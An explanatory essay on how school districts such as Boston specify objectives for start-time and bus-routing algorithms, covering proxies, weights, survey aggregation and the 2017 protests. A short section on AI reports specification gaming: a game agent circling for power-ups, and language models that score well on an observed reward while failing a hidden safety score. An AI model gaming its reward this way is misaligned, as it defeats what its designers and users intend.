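# What school start-time and assignment algorithm controversies reveal about objective specification

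## What it means to give a school system an objective

In the United States, local districts decide when each public school opens in the morning, where its buses run and, in many cities, which children attend it. Over the past two decades, several districts have given part of this work to optimization algorithms, computer programs that search a very large number of possible plans for one that scores well on some measure. Some of these efforts went badly. Boston computed new start times for its schools in 2017 and put the plan off after families protested. San Francisco turned to the researchers behind Boston's plan in 2021. Louisville's school bus service broke down in 2023, when it began using a contractor's new routes. People have also long argued over the algorithms that assign students to schools.

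Before any of these programs could run, someone had to write down what would count as a good plan. This full written statement is the specification, and much of the later argument was about what it included and left out.

### Why schools start at different times

More than half of American schoolchildren ride to school on a fleet of about half a million yellow buses. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), written by the researchers who built Boston's algorithm, reports that transportation takes over a tenth of the city's $1 billion school budget. A bus carries children for only one school at a time, but after dropping them off it can make trips for a second and a third school if those schools start late enough. So districts stagger their start times. Schools that start together form a tier, and with tiers at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 one bus can serve up to three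 schools in a morning. A district that started every school at 8:30 might need close to three times as many buses.

This saving means that "somebody has to go first", as the education researcher Kevin Bastian says in *Earlier School Times Don't Hurt Elementary Students' Learning, Research Shows* (Peetz, 2022).

In most districts the school board makes the choice by voting on staff proposals. The board of the School District of Indian River County, in Florida, voted unanimously in February 2026 to start high schools at 7:20, middle schools at 8:10 and elementary schools at 9:00. Staff had modeled the bus runs and gathered two rounds of comments. In Las Vegas, by contrast, the superintendent announced new times in January 2026, and a deputy explained them to the board two days later. State law sometimes narrows the choice. California bars most high schools from starting before 8:30 and most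 middle schools from starting before 8:00 (Valley, 2026, *Are schools hitting snooze on an easy academic boost?*).

Bertsimas and colleagues point out that many districts draw their bus routes by hand and so have no good way to tell what different start times would cost. Often the current timetable is the only one anybody can price, so districts tend to keep it.

### Why doctors want teenagers to start later

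Doctors advise against Indian River's order, in which the oldest students start first. During puberty, the body releases melatonin, the hormone that prepares it for sleep, later in the evening, and the pressure to sleep builds more slowly over the day. Most teenagers therefore cannot make up for an early bell by going to bed early. In 2014 the American Academy of Pediatrics urged middle and high schools to start at 8:30 or later (*School Starts Too Early for Teens, Pediatricians Agree*, Psychiatric News, 2014). Sleep specialists took the same position in 2017. Few schools had followed by the end of that decade. The average public high school opened at 8:00 in 2017–18, according to federal survey figures in Phi Delta Kappan. NCES (2020), the federal education statistics office, found that 26 percent of city high schools and 11 percent of rural ones started at 8:30 or later.

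In *School Start Times in Alabama*, Williams, Pyle and colleagues (2026) argue for later starts, citing studies that link them to better attendance, better mood and fewer car crashes. They concede that much of this research relies on students' own reports of their sleep and on comparisons without random assignment. The evidence on test scores is weaker. In one North Carolina study they cite, high schools that moved to earlier starts had 11 percent more absence and 50 percent more lateness, but no change in scores on the ACT, a college entrance exam.

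*A one-hour delayed school start improves sleep, sleepiness and inhibitory control* (Reynaud, Malevergne and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized trial at a French boarding school. Administrators randomly assigned four classes of 12- to 14-year-olds to keep starting at 8:00 or move to 9:00, and wrist sensors recorded sleep before the change and some months after. Students in the later group gained about 23 minutes of sleep a night relative to those who stayed at 8:00 (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 38 minutes). Only 50 students supplied usable sleep data, and none of them commuted to school. An earlier American study without random assignment, which the paper cites, found gains of 41 to 43 minutes from delays of 50 and 65 minutes. Later start times do seem to lengthen sleep, but by well under the length of the delay.

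If teenagers start later, younger children usually have to start earlier, and there is much less research on them. Bastian and a colleague studied North Carolina schools and found, Peetz reports, "near-zero effects" of early starts on elementary students' learning, with slightly more absence and slightly higher math scores. But Williams and colleagues cite a study of 718 elementary schools in Kentucky in which later starts went with less harassment and fewer suspensions. On balance, this evidence favors having elementary schools start first as far as the children's schooling goes, but it doesn't address who looks after a six-year-old when the school day ends in the early afternoon.

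### Two schools and one bus

Suppose a district has one elementary school and one high school, each with a single busload of students. Each school can start at 7:30 or 8:30, so there are four possible timetables. A bus that drops off one school's students by 7:30 can drop off the other's by 8:30.

| Elementary school | High school | Buses | Who starts at 7:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | 8:30 | 2 | nobody |
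| 7:30 | 8:30 | 1 | the young children |
| 8:30 | 7:30 | 1 | the teenagers |
| 7:30 | 7:30 | 2 | everybody |

The district now gives an algorithm an objective, which is a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. Here it is the number of buses, which the algorithm must minimize. Two timetables each need one bus, and which one the algorithm returns may depend only on the order in which a clerk typed in the schools. Families care most about whether the small children or the teenagers get up in the dark, but the specification doesn't include this. Either timetable is a correct answer to the problem the algorithm received, because both use the fewest possible buses.

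One repair is to add a constraint, a condition that every acceptable solution must meet however good it is otherwise. If no high school may start before 8:00, the last two timetables are ruled out and the algorithm puts the elementary school first. This works, but it is blunt, because the constraint applies whether the later high school start requires one extra bus or fifty.

The other repair is to count early starts as objectives too and to give each objective a weight, a number that sets how much it counts when the algorithm adds them up. Let *c* be the cost of a bus, and let *a* and *b* be the weights on an early start for the young children and for the teenagers, all greater than zero. The four timetables then score 2*c*, *c* + *a*, *c* + *b* and 2*c* + *a* + *b*, and the lowest score wins. If *a* is the smallest of the three numbers, the elementary school goes first. If *b* is the smallest,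 the high school does. If *c* is the smallest, the district buys a second bus and neither school starts early. The difficulty is now in choosing *a* and *b*, which no calculation about buses can supply. Someone has to decide how much money an hour of the morning is worth to a teenager, and whether it is worth more than the same hour to a six-year-old and the six-year-old's parents.

The timetable in the last row is never the best choice, however the objectives are weighted, because it needs two buses and still wakes everybody early. The other three make up the trade-off curve, the set of solutions in which one objective can improve only if another gets worse. An algorithm can be very good at finding this curve, which nobody could do by hand for a real city with a hundred or more schools, but choosing a point on it is a different kind of task.

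The table also uses start time as a proxy for children's tiredness, which is what people care about but is hard to measure. The proxy can be a loose one. In the French trial, a one-hour change in start time yielded 23 minutes of sleep. The way of counting matters as well. If an objective counts the students who start before 8:00, a move from 7:55 to 8:00 scores as a complete success, while a move from 7:00 to 7:55 scores as nothing, even though it does far more for a student's sleep.

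Fairfax County, Virginia, faced a version of the toy example in November 2026, with three kinds of school instead of two. Its middle schools start first, at 7:30. Staff offered the board a timetable with elementary schools first and middle schools last, in line with medical advice. *FCPS to survey community on possible school start time change* (Woolsey, 2026) reports that board members dismissed it at once. Some of the youngest children would have had to catch a bus at 6:15 a.m., and the plan needed 20 more drivers at over $1.6 million a year. The refusal implied something about the board's weights, although nobody had to write down a number. A year earlier, a board member in *School Board Update* (McDaniel, 2025) had estimated the cost of the county's equivalent of the second bus, moving middle schools without disrupting the other eleven grade levels, at about $15 million, and opposed any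 change for the time being.

### Whose weights?

It seems natural to take the weights from the people who will live with the result, which involves two steps. Elicitation is finding out what people value, through surveys, rankings, meetings or conversations. Aggregation is combining many people's values or rankings into one score or decision. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds, and the Clark County School District, which runs the public schools of Las Vegas, had trouble with both.

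In December 2025 the district surveyed its community on four scenarios. The one with the most support overall would have moved every school 30 minutes later. The Nevada Independent's *Community members are divided on upcoming Clark County school start time changes* reports that the district rejected it because parents of elementary students worried about children coming home in the dark. The district chose the runner-up, citing majority support among parents across all grade levels. The winner therefore depended on whether the district counted total support or gave extra weight to one group's objections.

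The elicitation also left out the option of keeping the existing start times, since the district's leaders felt strongly that they had to act. The chosen plan moved high schools from 7:00 to 8:30 but middle schools from 8:00 to 7:30. One mother of a seventh and an eighth grader told the board that she had used the survey to support later starts for her teenagers and had never wanted earlier ones. The district had learned what she thought of later starts in general and applied it to a plan that made her children start earlier. The change took effect in August 2026. Buses and drivers cost an extra $10.7 million, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Don't expect miracles from later school start times*.

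### The same problem in AI

Artificial intelligence researchers use the term "specification problem" for the general difficulty that a system pursues what its designers told it to pursue, which may differ from what they meant. Its best-known symptom is specification gaming, behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome; *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) takes this definition from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. A standard example, retold in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), is a boat in a racing game that speeds in circles collecting power-ups and never completes the race. Language models have the problem too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests leading models in small text-based worlds with two scores, an observed reward and a hidden one that tracks safety. In several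 worlds the models did well on the first score and failed on the second, without any training on the task. The bus program in the toy example is a milder case, because it exploits no loophole and only returns an answer without any information about what matters.

In *AI bus route fail*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) wrote of the breakdown in Louisville that how one optimizes usually matters less than "what you decide to optimize." Gelman proposed showing results to the drivers and school administrators who can see what is wrong with them, then solving the problem again. A reader objected that Louisville's objective may have been sound and its constraints incomplete. The objection is fair, since a missing constraint can ruin a plan as thoroughly as a wrong objective can, and it is a reason to examine the whole specification.

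### Four questions for each case

An objective can leave out something as ordinary as how younger children get to school. The Nevada Independent reported the worries of the head of the parent-teacher organization at one Las Vegas elementary school, who said older siblings commonly drop off younger ones on their way to middle school. The new schedule puts almost two hours between the two schools' bells. An objective that scores each school separately cannot account for this conflict, whatever weights the district chooses.

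Every specification needs proxies, so finding one proves little. In a school system's objective, the number of buses may stand in for money, start times for sleep, and survey scores for what families want. The important question is whether each proxy still tracked the real concern under the plan the algorithm produced, which may be unlike anything the district had tried before.

The Las Vegas case shows why it helps to look for the rule used to combine people's values, even where nobody announced one, and to check who answered and what choices they had.

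A school system's goal may be unattainable. In the toy district, no timetable can use only one bus and start every school at 8:00 or later, so a board that insists on both can't get what it wants by improving the algorithm. Disagreement among families can have a similar effect. Bertsimas and colleagues believe that districts have no hope of satisfying even most of their constituents on start times. If they are right, an angry public meeting is weak evidence that anyone specified the objective badly, because a well-specified plan would have angered many families too.

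## Boston 2017: how start times were turned into a formula

The belief that no timetable can satisfy most families comes from Boston, where Bertsimas and colleagues worked with the school district in 2017. In 1990 the district had sorted its schools into tiers starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The tiers were supposed to swap times every five years, but the district never enforced this, and most schools still had their 1990 times. About 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, and those from poorer families were more likely to start before 7:30. Many elementary schools, by contrast, finished too late. Nearly half of the district's schools had recently lengthened their day by 40 minutes, and according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), a third of elementary students now got out at 4:10. Parents complained that young children had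 to walk home in the dark.

Officials had no good way to estimate what a change in start times would cost. *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, reports that in 2016 a new start time at a single school unexpectedly added more than $1 million to costs. So in April 2017 the district held a public competition. It published its routing rules and approximate student addresses, and asked entrants for bus routes and start times. Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at MIT, and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won both parts. In MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools*, Delarue says the aim was to "understand what the cost would be for any particular set of bell times". The model therefore began as a way to count buses, and the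 district's other goals came later.

### Routing the buses

The team's routing program, BiRD (Bi-objective Routing Decomposition), takes the start times as given and searches for routes that use as few buses as possible. It begins by assigning students to stops. Each student has a list of permitted stops within walking distance, and a student who must be picked up at the door has only that one stop. The program searches for an assignment with few stops, and a weight sets how much students' walking distance counts.

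Next the program builds routes for each school separately. It starts a trip at a random stop and keeps adding whichever stop lengthens the trip least, until the bus is full or some student would have to ride too long. It repeats this many times to build a large pool of possible trips, then selects a set that reaches every stop while minimizing the number of trips plus a weighted measure of the time students spend riding. By changing that weight, the program produces several route plans for the same school, some with a few long trips and others with more trips that are shorter.

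The method needs several plans for each school because the best plan for one school can be a poor one for the district. Suppose School A starts at 7:30 and needs three buses. School B starts at 8:30, and its students can ride on two trips of 70 minutes or three trips of 40 minutes. For School B alone, the two long trips are better. But a bus that unloads at School A at 7:30 can't finish a 70-minute trip by 8:30, so the long trips need two more buses, and the district needs five in total. The three short trips can reuse School A's buses, so the district needs only three.

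BiRD therefore chooses a plan for each school, considering all schools together, to minimize the number of buses across the city. It then writes a schedule for each bus that covers both morning and afternoon. Martin told K-12 Dive, an education news site, that the method finds the plan that "interfaces the best with other schools". In simulated districts, giving the program two plans per school to choose from instead of one cut the number of buses by 20 percent, while adding more plans made little further difference.

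Boston had been running 650 buses on routes that a team of ten drew by hand in about 3,000 hours. The program took half an hour to produce routes that needed 530 buses, 18 percent fewer, for an estimated saving of $10 million to $15 million a year. To ease the transition, the district cut only 50 buses in the first year and put the saving at about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. Later estimates of the saving run from $3 million to $5 million, and MuckRock notes that the figure is hard to determine because enrollment and students' needs keep changing. After two years, the district was running around 620 buses and had cut nearly 400 trips, according to The 74, another education news site.

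The objective in this part of the work was uncontroversial, and constraints on walking distance, riding time and wheelchair access ruled out the most obvious ways of cutting buses at students' expense. Punctuality was less well protected. The model treats travel times as fixed and known, so the team allowed for traffic by scheduling buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell, although unloading takes about three. In September 2019 a new superintendent was still worried about persistently late buses. The routes may not have caused the delays, but a program that minimizes the number of buses does not optimize for punctuality beyond the margin written into it.

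### A stand-in for the number of buses

Half an hour is fast for calculating one timetable's routes, but there are far too many timetables to try them all. If each of Boston's 125 public schools can start at any of nine times, 15 minutes apart, there are 9¹²⁵ combinations, a number 120 digits long. To search them, the team needed something much quicker to calculate than a full set of routes.

They used a proxy built from pairs of trips. Take a trip *R* and a later trip *R*′, and let *g* be the gap in minutes between the end of the first and the start of the second. Let *T* be the longest gap at which it is still worth using the same bus. The cost of the pair is

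cost(*R*, *R*′) = −(1 − *g*/*T*) when *g* lies between 0 and *T*, and 0 otherwise.

A negative cost is a credit. If *T* is 30 minutes, the cost is −0.8 for a gap of 6 minutes, −0.2 for a gap of 24 minutes, and 0 for a gap of 45 minutes. The cost is also 0 when one bus cannot make both trips. For any two schools and any two start times, the team added up these costs over every trip in every route plan of both schools. The total is strongly negative when many buses could go straight from one school's trips to the other's.

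When the team minimized the proxy, too few schools started early or late, and the city needed more buses. The team attributes this to the proxy scoring only two schools at a time. The problem probably arises because a school that starts in the middle of the morning can pair with both earlier and later schools and gets credit for both, even though a bus can't be in two places at once. To correct for this, the team added a second term that rewards widely spaced start times and tuned its weight on data.

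They could find and fix the flaw because BiRD can route the buses for any timetable the proxy favors, which gives a bus count to check the proxy against. In a simulated district, spreading the bus trips evenly over three tiers, roughly what districts try to do by hand, took 151 buses. Choosing the tiers with the proxy took 136, and letting the middle tier start at any five-minute mark between 8:00 and 9:00 took 134. For Boston, the team found start times that needed 450 buses, compared with 530 for the existing ones.

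### The weighted sum

A timetable that needs 450 buses might still send every teenager to school at 7:30. The full model therefore adds the district's other objectives to the bus cost. In slightly simplified notation, it is

minimize Σ *w*ₖ · *c*ₖ(*S*, *t*, *S*′, *t*′) · *z*(*S*, *t*, *S*′, *t*′)

The sum runs over every objective *k*, every pair of schools and every pair of start times the district allows for those schools. The symbols mean the following.

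- *S* and *S*′ are two schools, and *t* and *t*′ are possible start times for them.
- *z*(*S*, *t*, *S*′, *t*′) is the decision. It equals 1 if the timetable starts school *S* at time *t* and school *S*′ at time *t*′, and 0 if it doesn't. A constraint gives each school exactly one start time.
- *c*ₖ(*S*, *t*, *S*′, *t*′) is how bad that combination is according to objective *k*. For the bus objective, this is the proxy just described.
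- *w*ₖ is the weight on objective *k*, which the district chooses.

Many objectives concern one school at a time, and for these the model pairs the school with itself. To count teenagers who start too early, for example, a modeler can set the penalty for a high school with 900 students to 900 for any start time before 8:00 and to 0 from 8:00 on. Other objectives involve two different schools. The district didn't want large neighboring high schools to let out together, because crowds at the nearby transit stops could be unsafe, and the model can penalize that combination heavily or forbid it.

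Pairs also make it possible to include fairness between groups. The modeler chooses a measure of how bad a start time is, averages it over two groups of schools, and adds the square of the difference to the sum. The formula works for any such measure. In Boston, elementary schools started later in wealthier neighborhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. The district could have evened out either the start times themselves or how far each group's times would move. The law professor Ellen Goodman raises the question of which to choose in a two-part essay that concludes with *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). The two kinds of fairness conflict when existing start times are unequal, because equalizing them requires moving some groups' times much more than others'.

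No known method solves a problem like this exactly for a whole city. The program starts from a random timetable, picks a school at random, finds its best time while all the others stay fixed, and repeats until no single change can improve the total. It then starts again from another random timetable and keeps the best result. Tests on simulated districts suggest that this comes close to the optimum. The result is also fairly easy to interpret, since improving the score would require changing at least two schools' start times at once.

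The model's designers wanted officials to try different weights, and they say they explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for Boston. The paper calls the scenario that the district picked "Optimal". In this kind of model, "optimal" can only mean the lowest total under a particular set of weights, and the paper does not list those weights.

### Scoring the survey

One possible objective was to give people the start times they liked. In the fall of 2016, before the competition, the district surveyed parents and school staff online and by phone. They rated eleven start times, every 15 minutes from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 ("strongly dislike") to 7 ("strongly like"). Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a slide presentation to the School Committee (Boston's school board), reports answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. Those parents had about 7,500 of the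 district's more than 54,000 students.

Bertsimas and colleagues describe how these ratings became a single preference score for any timetable:

1. Rescale each person's ratings so that their favorite time gets 1 and their least favorite gets 0. The rescaled value is (rating − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
2. Add three "dummy parents" to every school, whose preferences equal the average of all parents in the survey.
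3. For each school, average the values for its assigned start time, counting parents twice as much as staff. The district chose this ratio.
4. Average the schools' results, weighting each school by its enrollment.

The researchers rescaled the ratings because people use scales differently. Some parents rated every start time 1 or 2 and others rated every one 6 or 7, and the difference may reflect temperament more than circumstances. But rescaling can change which start time ranks first. In the invented example below, three parents at one school rate three start times.

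| | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent's ratings | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Second parent's ratings | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Third parent's ratings | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average rating** | 2.33 | **3.67** | 1.67 |
| First parent, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second parent, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third parent, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average after rescaling** | **0.67** | 0.33 | 0 |

Rescaling changes the start time with the best average from 8:30 to 7:30. The first parent may lose a job if school starts at any time but 8:30, while the other two slightly prefer 7:30 and don't much like any of the choices. Rescaling sets the gap between each parent's best and worst choices to 1, so the two slight preferences for 7:30 outweigh the first parent's need for 8:30.

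The ratings alone don't show that the raw averages are right. Perhaps the second and third parents are cautious people who never use the ends of a scale, and a gap between 3 and 2 means as much to them as a gap between 7 and 1 means to the first. Using raw averages requires assuming that a step on the scale means the same to everybody, while rescaling the ratings requires assuming that everybody has the same amount at stake. For start times, the second assumption looks hard to defend, since one family may only have to set an alarm earlier while another has to pay for a new after-school program. A survey could have asked families directly what they would have to do if their school moved to a given time.

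The dummy parents pull a school's average toward the district's. This is reasonable when only two or three parents answer, because their views may be a poor guide to everybody else's. The pull weakens as more parents answer. At a large elementary school with 76 responses, shown in the presentation to the School Committee, three dummy parents would make up about 4 percent of the parent weight. At a school where only three parents answered, they would make up half.

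This can reverse a result. Suppose that parents across the district, after rescaling, give 7:30 an average of 0.4, 8:30 an average of 0.8 and 9:30 an average of 0.4. Adding three dummy parents with these averages lowers the invented school's score for 7:30 from 0.67 to 0.53 and raises its score for 8:30 from 0.33 to 0.57, so 8:30 wins again.

In Boston, response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. Weighting schools by enrollment kept these schools from counting for less in the total, but because of the dummy parents, a larger share of the preferences counted for them came from parents elsewhere. That does no harm if poor and well-off families want the same start times. Bertsimas and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether families with different incomes wanted different times for their younger children, because too few people answered at some schools.

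### From preferences to four goals

The district eventually gave up on maximizing the preference score. The most popular times were between 8:00 and 8:30, but parents otherwise disagreed. At the school with 76 responses, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. At Boston Renaissance, which started at 7:30, only 17 percent of parents named that time as their favorite, and the other parents' choices were spread across the morning. According to the researchers, officials decided that an average score wasn't very meaningful when every time had both supporters and critics at every school. The district's presentation quotes a parent who reached the same conclusion and wanted to take parental preference "largely off the table".

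Cost was a better reason to drop the average than disagreement. People take averages because opinions differ, and a time that 70 percent of a school's parents like is still a better choice for them than one that 20 percent like. But the team's trade-off curve between the preference score and the number of buses showed that each additional point of satisfaction could take dozens more buses, because the favorite times are bunched together in the middle of the morning and schools that start together can't share buses. Bertsimas and colleagues put the cost at tens of millions of dollars. Based on the district's first-year saving of about $100,000 a bus, a few dozen buses would cost several million a year, which is less but still a lot for a small gain.

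This curve gave the district its first chance to see any of its start-time trade-offs in numbers. But it measured the preference score, so it reflected everything that had gone into that score. Once rescaled, the ratings no longer distinguished the families with the most to lose from the rest. The curve could therefore show that pleasing people on average is expensive, but not whether a cheaper plan would have spared those families.

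Officials turned to broader values that people seemed to share. They collected these at 17 meetings and through an online form as well as in the survey. (The presentation speaks of engaging about 20,000 people, a total that appears to include more than 10,000 website views.) The result was four goals:

- as many high school students as possible should start after 8:00;
- as few elementary students as possible should finish after 4:00;
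- schools with many special education students should get priority;
- money saved on buses should go to classrooms.

The district wanted to pursue all of these criteria equitably. In December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously that future start times should optimize them.

The model kept the preference score only for the special education goal. It maximized the score at schools with many special education students, weighting each school by how many it had. For that goal, the district still relied on the survey, including the dummy parents.

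People can agree on a list of goals much more easily than on how to weight them. As in Las Vegas, support for later high school starts didn't show how much earlier people would let younger children start, and the survey had no question about this. Citizens for Public Schools (2018), an advocacy group that opposed the plan, complained to the School Committee that the district had asked parents only for "general opinions on desirable school schedules" and had never shown them the changes it was considering.

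The elementary goal only counted students against a threshold, so a school that let out at 1:30 scored as well as one that let out at 3:55, and the choice between them depended on the rest of the formula. Because most high schools were moving past 8:00, elementary schools had to take most of the early start times needed to meet the bus objective, which meant early dismissals. After meeting the researchers, Ito wrote in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that they could have added constraints against extreme cases such as a 1:30 dismissal. A second threshold, counting elementary students who finish before 2:00, would have been just as easy to include.

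### The predicted effects

The plan did very well on the measures it was built to improve. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students dismissed after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston could reduce both at little or no cost, which suggests that the old timetable was far from the trade-off curve.

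The plan also did well on fairness in start times. Goodman reports that under the old timetable, white students were the only racial group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00, and only 39 percent of them started then. Under the new plan, about 54 percent of students in every major group would have started in that hour. This kind of fairness concerns the start times people end up with, and doesn't account for how much their start times would change or how easily they could adjust.

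Estimates of the savings vary. Bertsimas and colleagues cite up to $18 million for classrooms, and Sparks (2019), in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*, gives $20 million a year. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account of the project, puts the annual saving at $12 million on top of what the new routes had already saved. The estimates probably differ partly because some count the first 50 buses and others don't. All these figures are predictions, because the district withdrew the plan after protests, before the new start times took effect.

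### The weight on change

None of the four goals was to limit how much start times changed. About 84 percent of Boston's 125 schools would have had a new start time, and the median change was an hour. According to the office of Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, 17 elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more.

The model could have included the disruption caused by changing start times. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list objectives they explored with the district, the first of which is limiting change from current start times. To do this, a modeler gives each school a penalty of zero at its current time and a positive penalty at any other, and chooses how the penalty grows with the size of the change. If it grows in proportion to the minutes moved, shifting one school by two hours is as bad as shifting eight schools by 15 minutes each. If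 it grows with the square of the minutes, the two-hour shift is eight times as bad, and the program will favor schedules that spread the disruption across schools.

Nobody seems to have published what weight, if any, Boston gave to limiting change. The best evidence is in the first part of Goodman's essay in The Regulatory Review, which says school administrators told the School Committee that the goals had been chosen over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system". So officials knew about this objective and ranked it below the chosen goals. It is unclear whether it then had a small weight or none, but the size of the changes suggests that it had little influence.

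Even a small weight on disruption can rule out changes that save very little. Suppose that starting a 400-student school an hour earlier would save one bus, or about $100,000 a year, which is $250 per student. The district should make the change only if it thinks the disruption costs a family less than $250 a year. With a weight of zero, the program makes the change regardless, and would do so even to save $100. A timetable made this way can contain many changes that bring almost no benefit.

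Still, much of the change was probably unavoidable. Three quarters of high school students started before 8:00, and no plan could fix that without changing the start times of most high schools, and of other schools to make room for them. The team would have had to solve the problem repeatedly, giving more weight to limiting change each time and measuring how much worse the plan did on the other goals, to separate the necessary changes from the incidental ones. This would have produced a second trade-off curve, like the one for the preference score. Goodman thinks a run that gave stability more weight might have won more support, though it would have been somewhat less equitable.

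Other researchers have included changes in start times among their models' objectives. Banerjee and Smilowitz (2019), in *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem*, describe a German model from 2006 that ranks seven objectives in strict order, with the total change in start times sixth. Their own model gives change much higher priority, because the district they worked with wanted its schools to stay close to their current times and to share any disruption fairly. It minimizes the harm from new start times at the worst-affected school, then at the second worst, and so on. Unlike a weighted sum, this method can't accept a very bad result at one school in exchange for small gains at many others, but it may need more buses.

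When Boston postponed its plan, Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that the same formula could include the families' concerns as further objectives. This is true of many of the concerns. The formula can even represent parents with children at two schools, the problem that came up in Las Vegas, because it already assigns penalties to pairs of schools and pairs of times. The appendix describes a similar term for partner schools that share activities or buses and need compatible hours. To cover siblings, a modeler would penalize a long gap between the start times of any two schools that share many families, in proportion to the number of shared families.

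## Boston 2017: why families rejected the new start times

The district had consulted people before it published a new start time for every school, but it heard most of these concerns, including the one about siblings, only afterward. Ellen Goodman's essay in The Regulatory Review counts about 10,000 students, family members and staff consulted, and 17 community meetings. Boston Public Schools' presentation to the School Committee suggests where the total comes from. About 8,500 people had answered the survey in 2016, before the district had a model or a plan to show them, and another 1,660 had filled in an online form. The 17 meetings, held between October 17 and November 15, 2017, reached just over 300 community members, or about 18 a meeting. The district also had a 22-person working group, but only two members were listed as parents, and its three students all attended Boston Latin School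 or Boston Latin Academy, which were both about to get later starts.

### Sixteen days in December

On Wednesday, December 6, 2017, the School Committee unanimously adopted a policy that start times should serve the four goals. The district released the times for individual schools the next day, according to the local reporter Seth Daniel. By Sunday morning, more than 4,500 people had signed a petition against the new times, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*. The count later passed 8,000.

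The list gave about 105 schools a new start time. Seventeen of them, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later. Ten start times, every 15 minutes from 7:15 to 9:30, would replace the three main tiers.

| School | Old hours | New hours |
|---|---|---|
| Charlestown High | 7:30–1:50 | 8:30–2:50 |
| Edwards Middle | 7:15–2:05 | 9:30–4:20 |
| Eliot (kindergarten to grade 8) | 8:30–3:00 | 9:15–3:55 |
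| Harvard-Kent Elementary | 9:30–4:10 | 9:15–3:55 |
| Mendell Elementary | ends 4:10 | ends 1:55 |
| Henderson (pre-kindergarten to grade 12) | starts 8:30 | starts 7:15 |

The new start times pleased people at Charlestown High, where many students live on the other side of the city and some had been catching a public bus at around 5:30 a.m. Most of the anger came from families with younger children. On December 13, more than 80 people signed up to complain at a School Committee meeting, where some of the audience booed Superintendent Tommy Chang. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) quotes a mother who said that officials had not thought about "elementary school children at the bus stop at 6:30 in the morning". Some parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms".

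The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and two other groups publicly opposed the plan the next day. Five city councilors asked the district to reconsider. On December 15 Chang called the policy sound but promised ten more public meetings and a final list of times in mid-January. Michelle Wu, the council president, threatened to vote against the school budget if the new times did not change.

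Chang withdrew the new start times on December 22, sixteen days after the vote, and the final list was never released. Parents had planned a demonstration at City Hall for that day, according to CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang wrote that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The teachers' union welcomed the decision but pointed out that it was bad news for schools that finished after 4:10 and for the many families who had been happy about later high school start times.

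### What the new times would have cost families

Parents of young children worried most about the afternoon. At the Mendell school, where the day would have ended 135 minutes earlier, a lawyer whose wife also worked said that their five-year-old might have to spend 11 hours a day at school. A single mother of five told the School Committee that she already couldn't afford after-school programs. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* cites a parent who said that the YMCA in West Roxbury charged more than $700 a month to look after two children from 3:25 to 6:00. That was a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

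Goodman describes how families with children of different ages suddenly faced 90 minutes of getting everyone out of the house and as many as three bus schedules. Some parents of teenagers objected too, because a later finish would cut into jobs and sports.

The table also shows how the 4:00 threshold for elementary dismissals could distort a timetable. The Harvard-Kent had hoped to start at 8:30 or 8:45. Its schedule moved only 15 minutes earlier, but this counted as an improvement because dismissal moved from after 4:00 to 3:55. The Eliot school's dismissal moved 45 minutes later, also to 3:55. Its families had liked the old schedule, but the change didn't count as a loss because dismissal was still before 4:00. The predicted fall in late dismissals therefore included some changes that families would barely have noticed and didn't reflect some that they hated.

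### Equal shares of early starts

Chang's main defense at the hearing was fairness. Among elementary students, 10 percent of white children started before 8:00, compared with 27 percent of Latino and 31 percent of Black children. Under the new plan, just under half of each group would have started before 8:00. The share starting in the popular hour between 8:00 and 9:00 would have risen to about 54 percent for every major racial group, according to the district's equity analysis.

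These comparisons seem to conflict, since one describes an improvement for everybody and the other describes much earlier mornings. QUEST's *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times*, a post by a Boston parents' group, objected that Black, Latino, white and Asian families would all lose starts between 8:00 and 9:00, which seems to contradict the figure of 54 percent starting in that hour. The 54 percent probably covers all grades, while QUEST had younger children in mind. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the NAACP and its partners say that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students would have started before 8:00 or after 9:00, which leaves less than a third starting between those times. If elementary students make up half of a group, about three-quarters of its older students would have to start between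 8:00 and 9:00 for the group's average to reach 54 percent.

The plan would have evened out start times between races, but among young children it would have done so largely by giving every group more early starts. The share with early starts would have risen most for white children, from 10 percent to nearly half. This may partly explain why the crowd at the hearing was mostly white.

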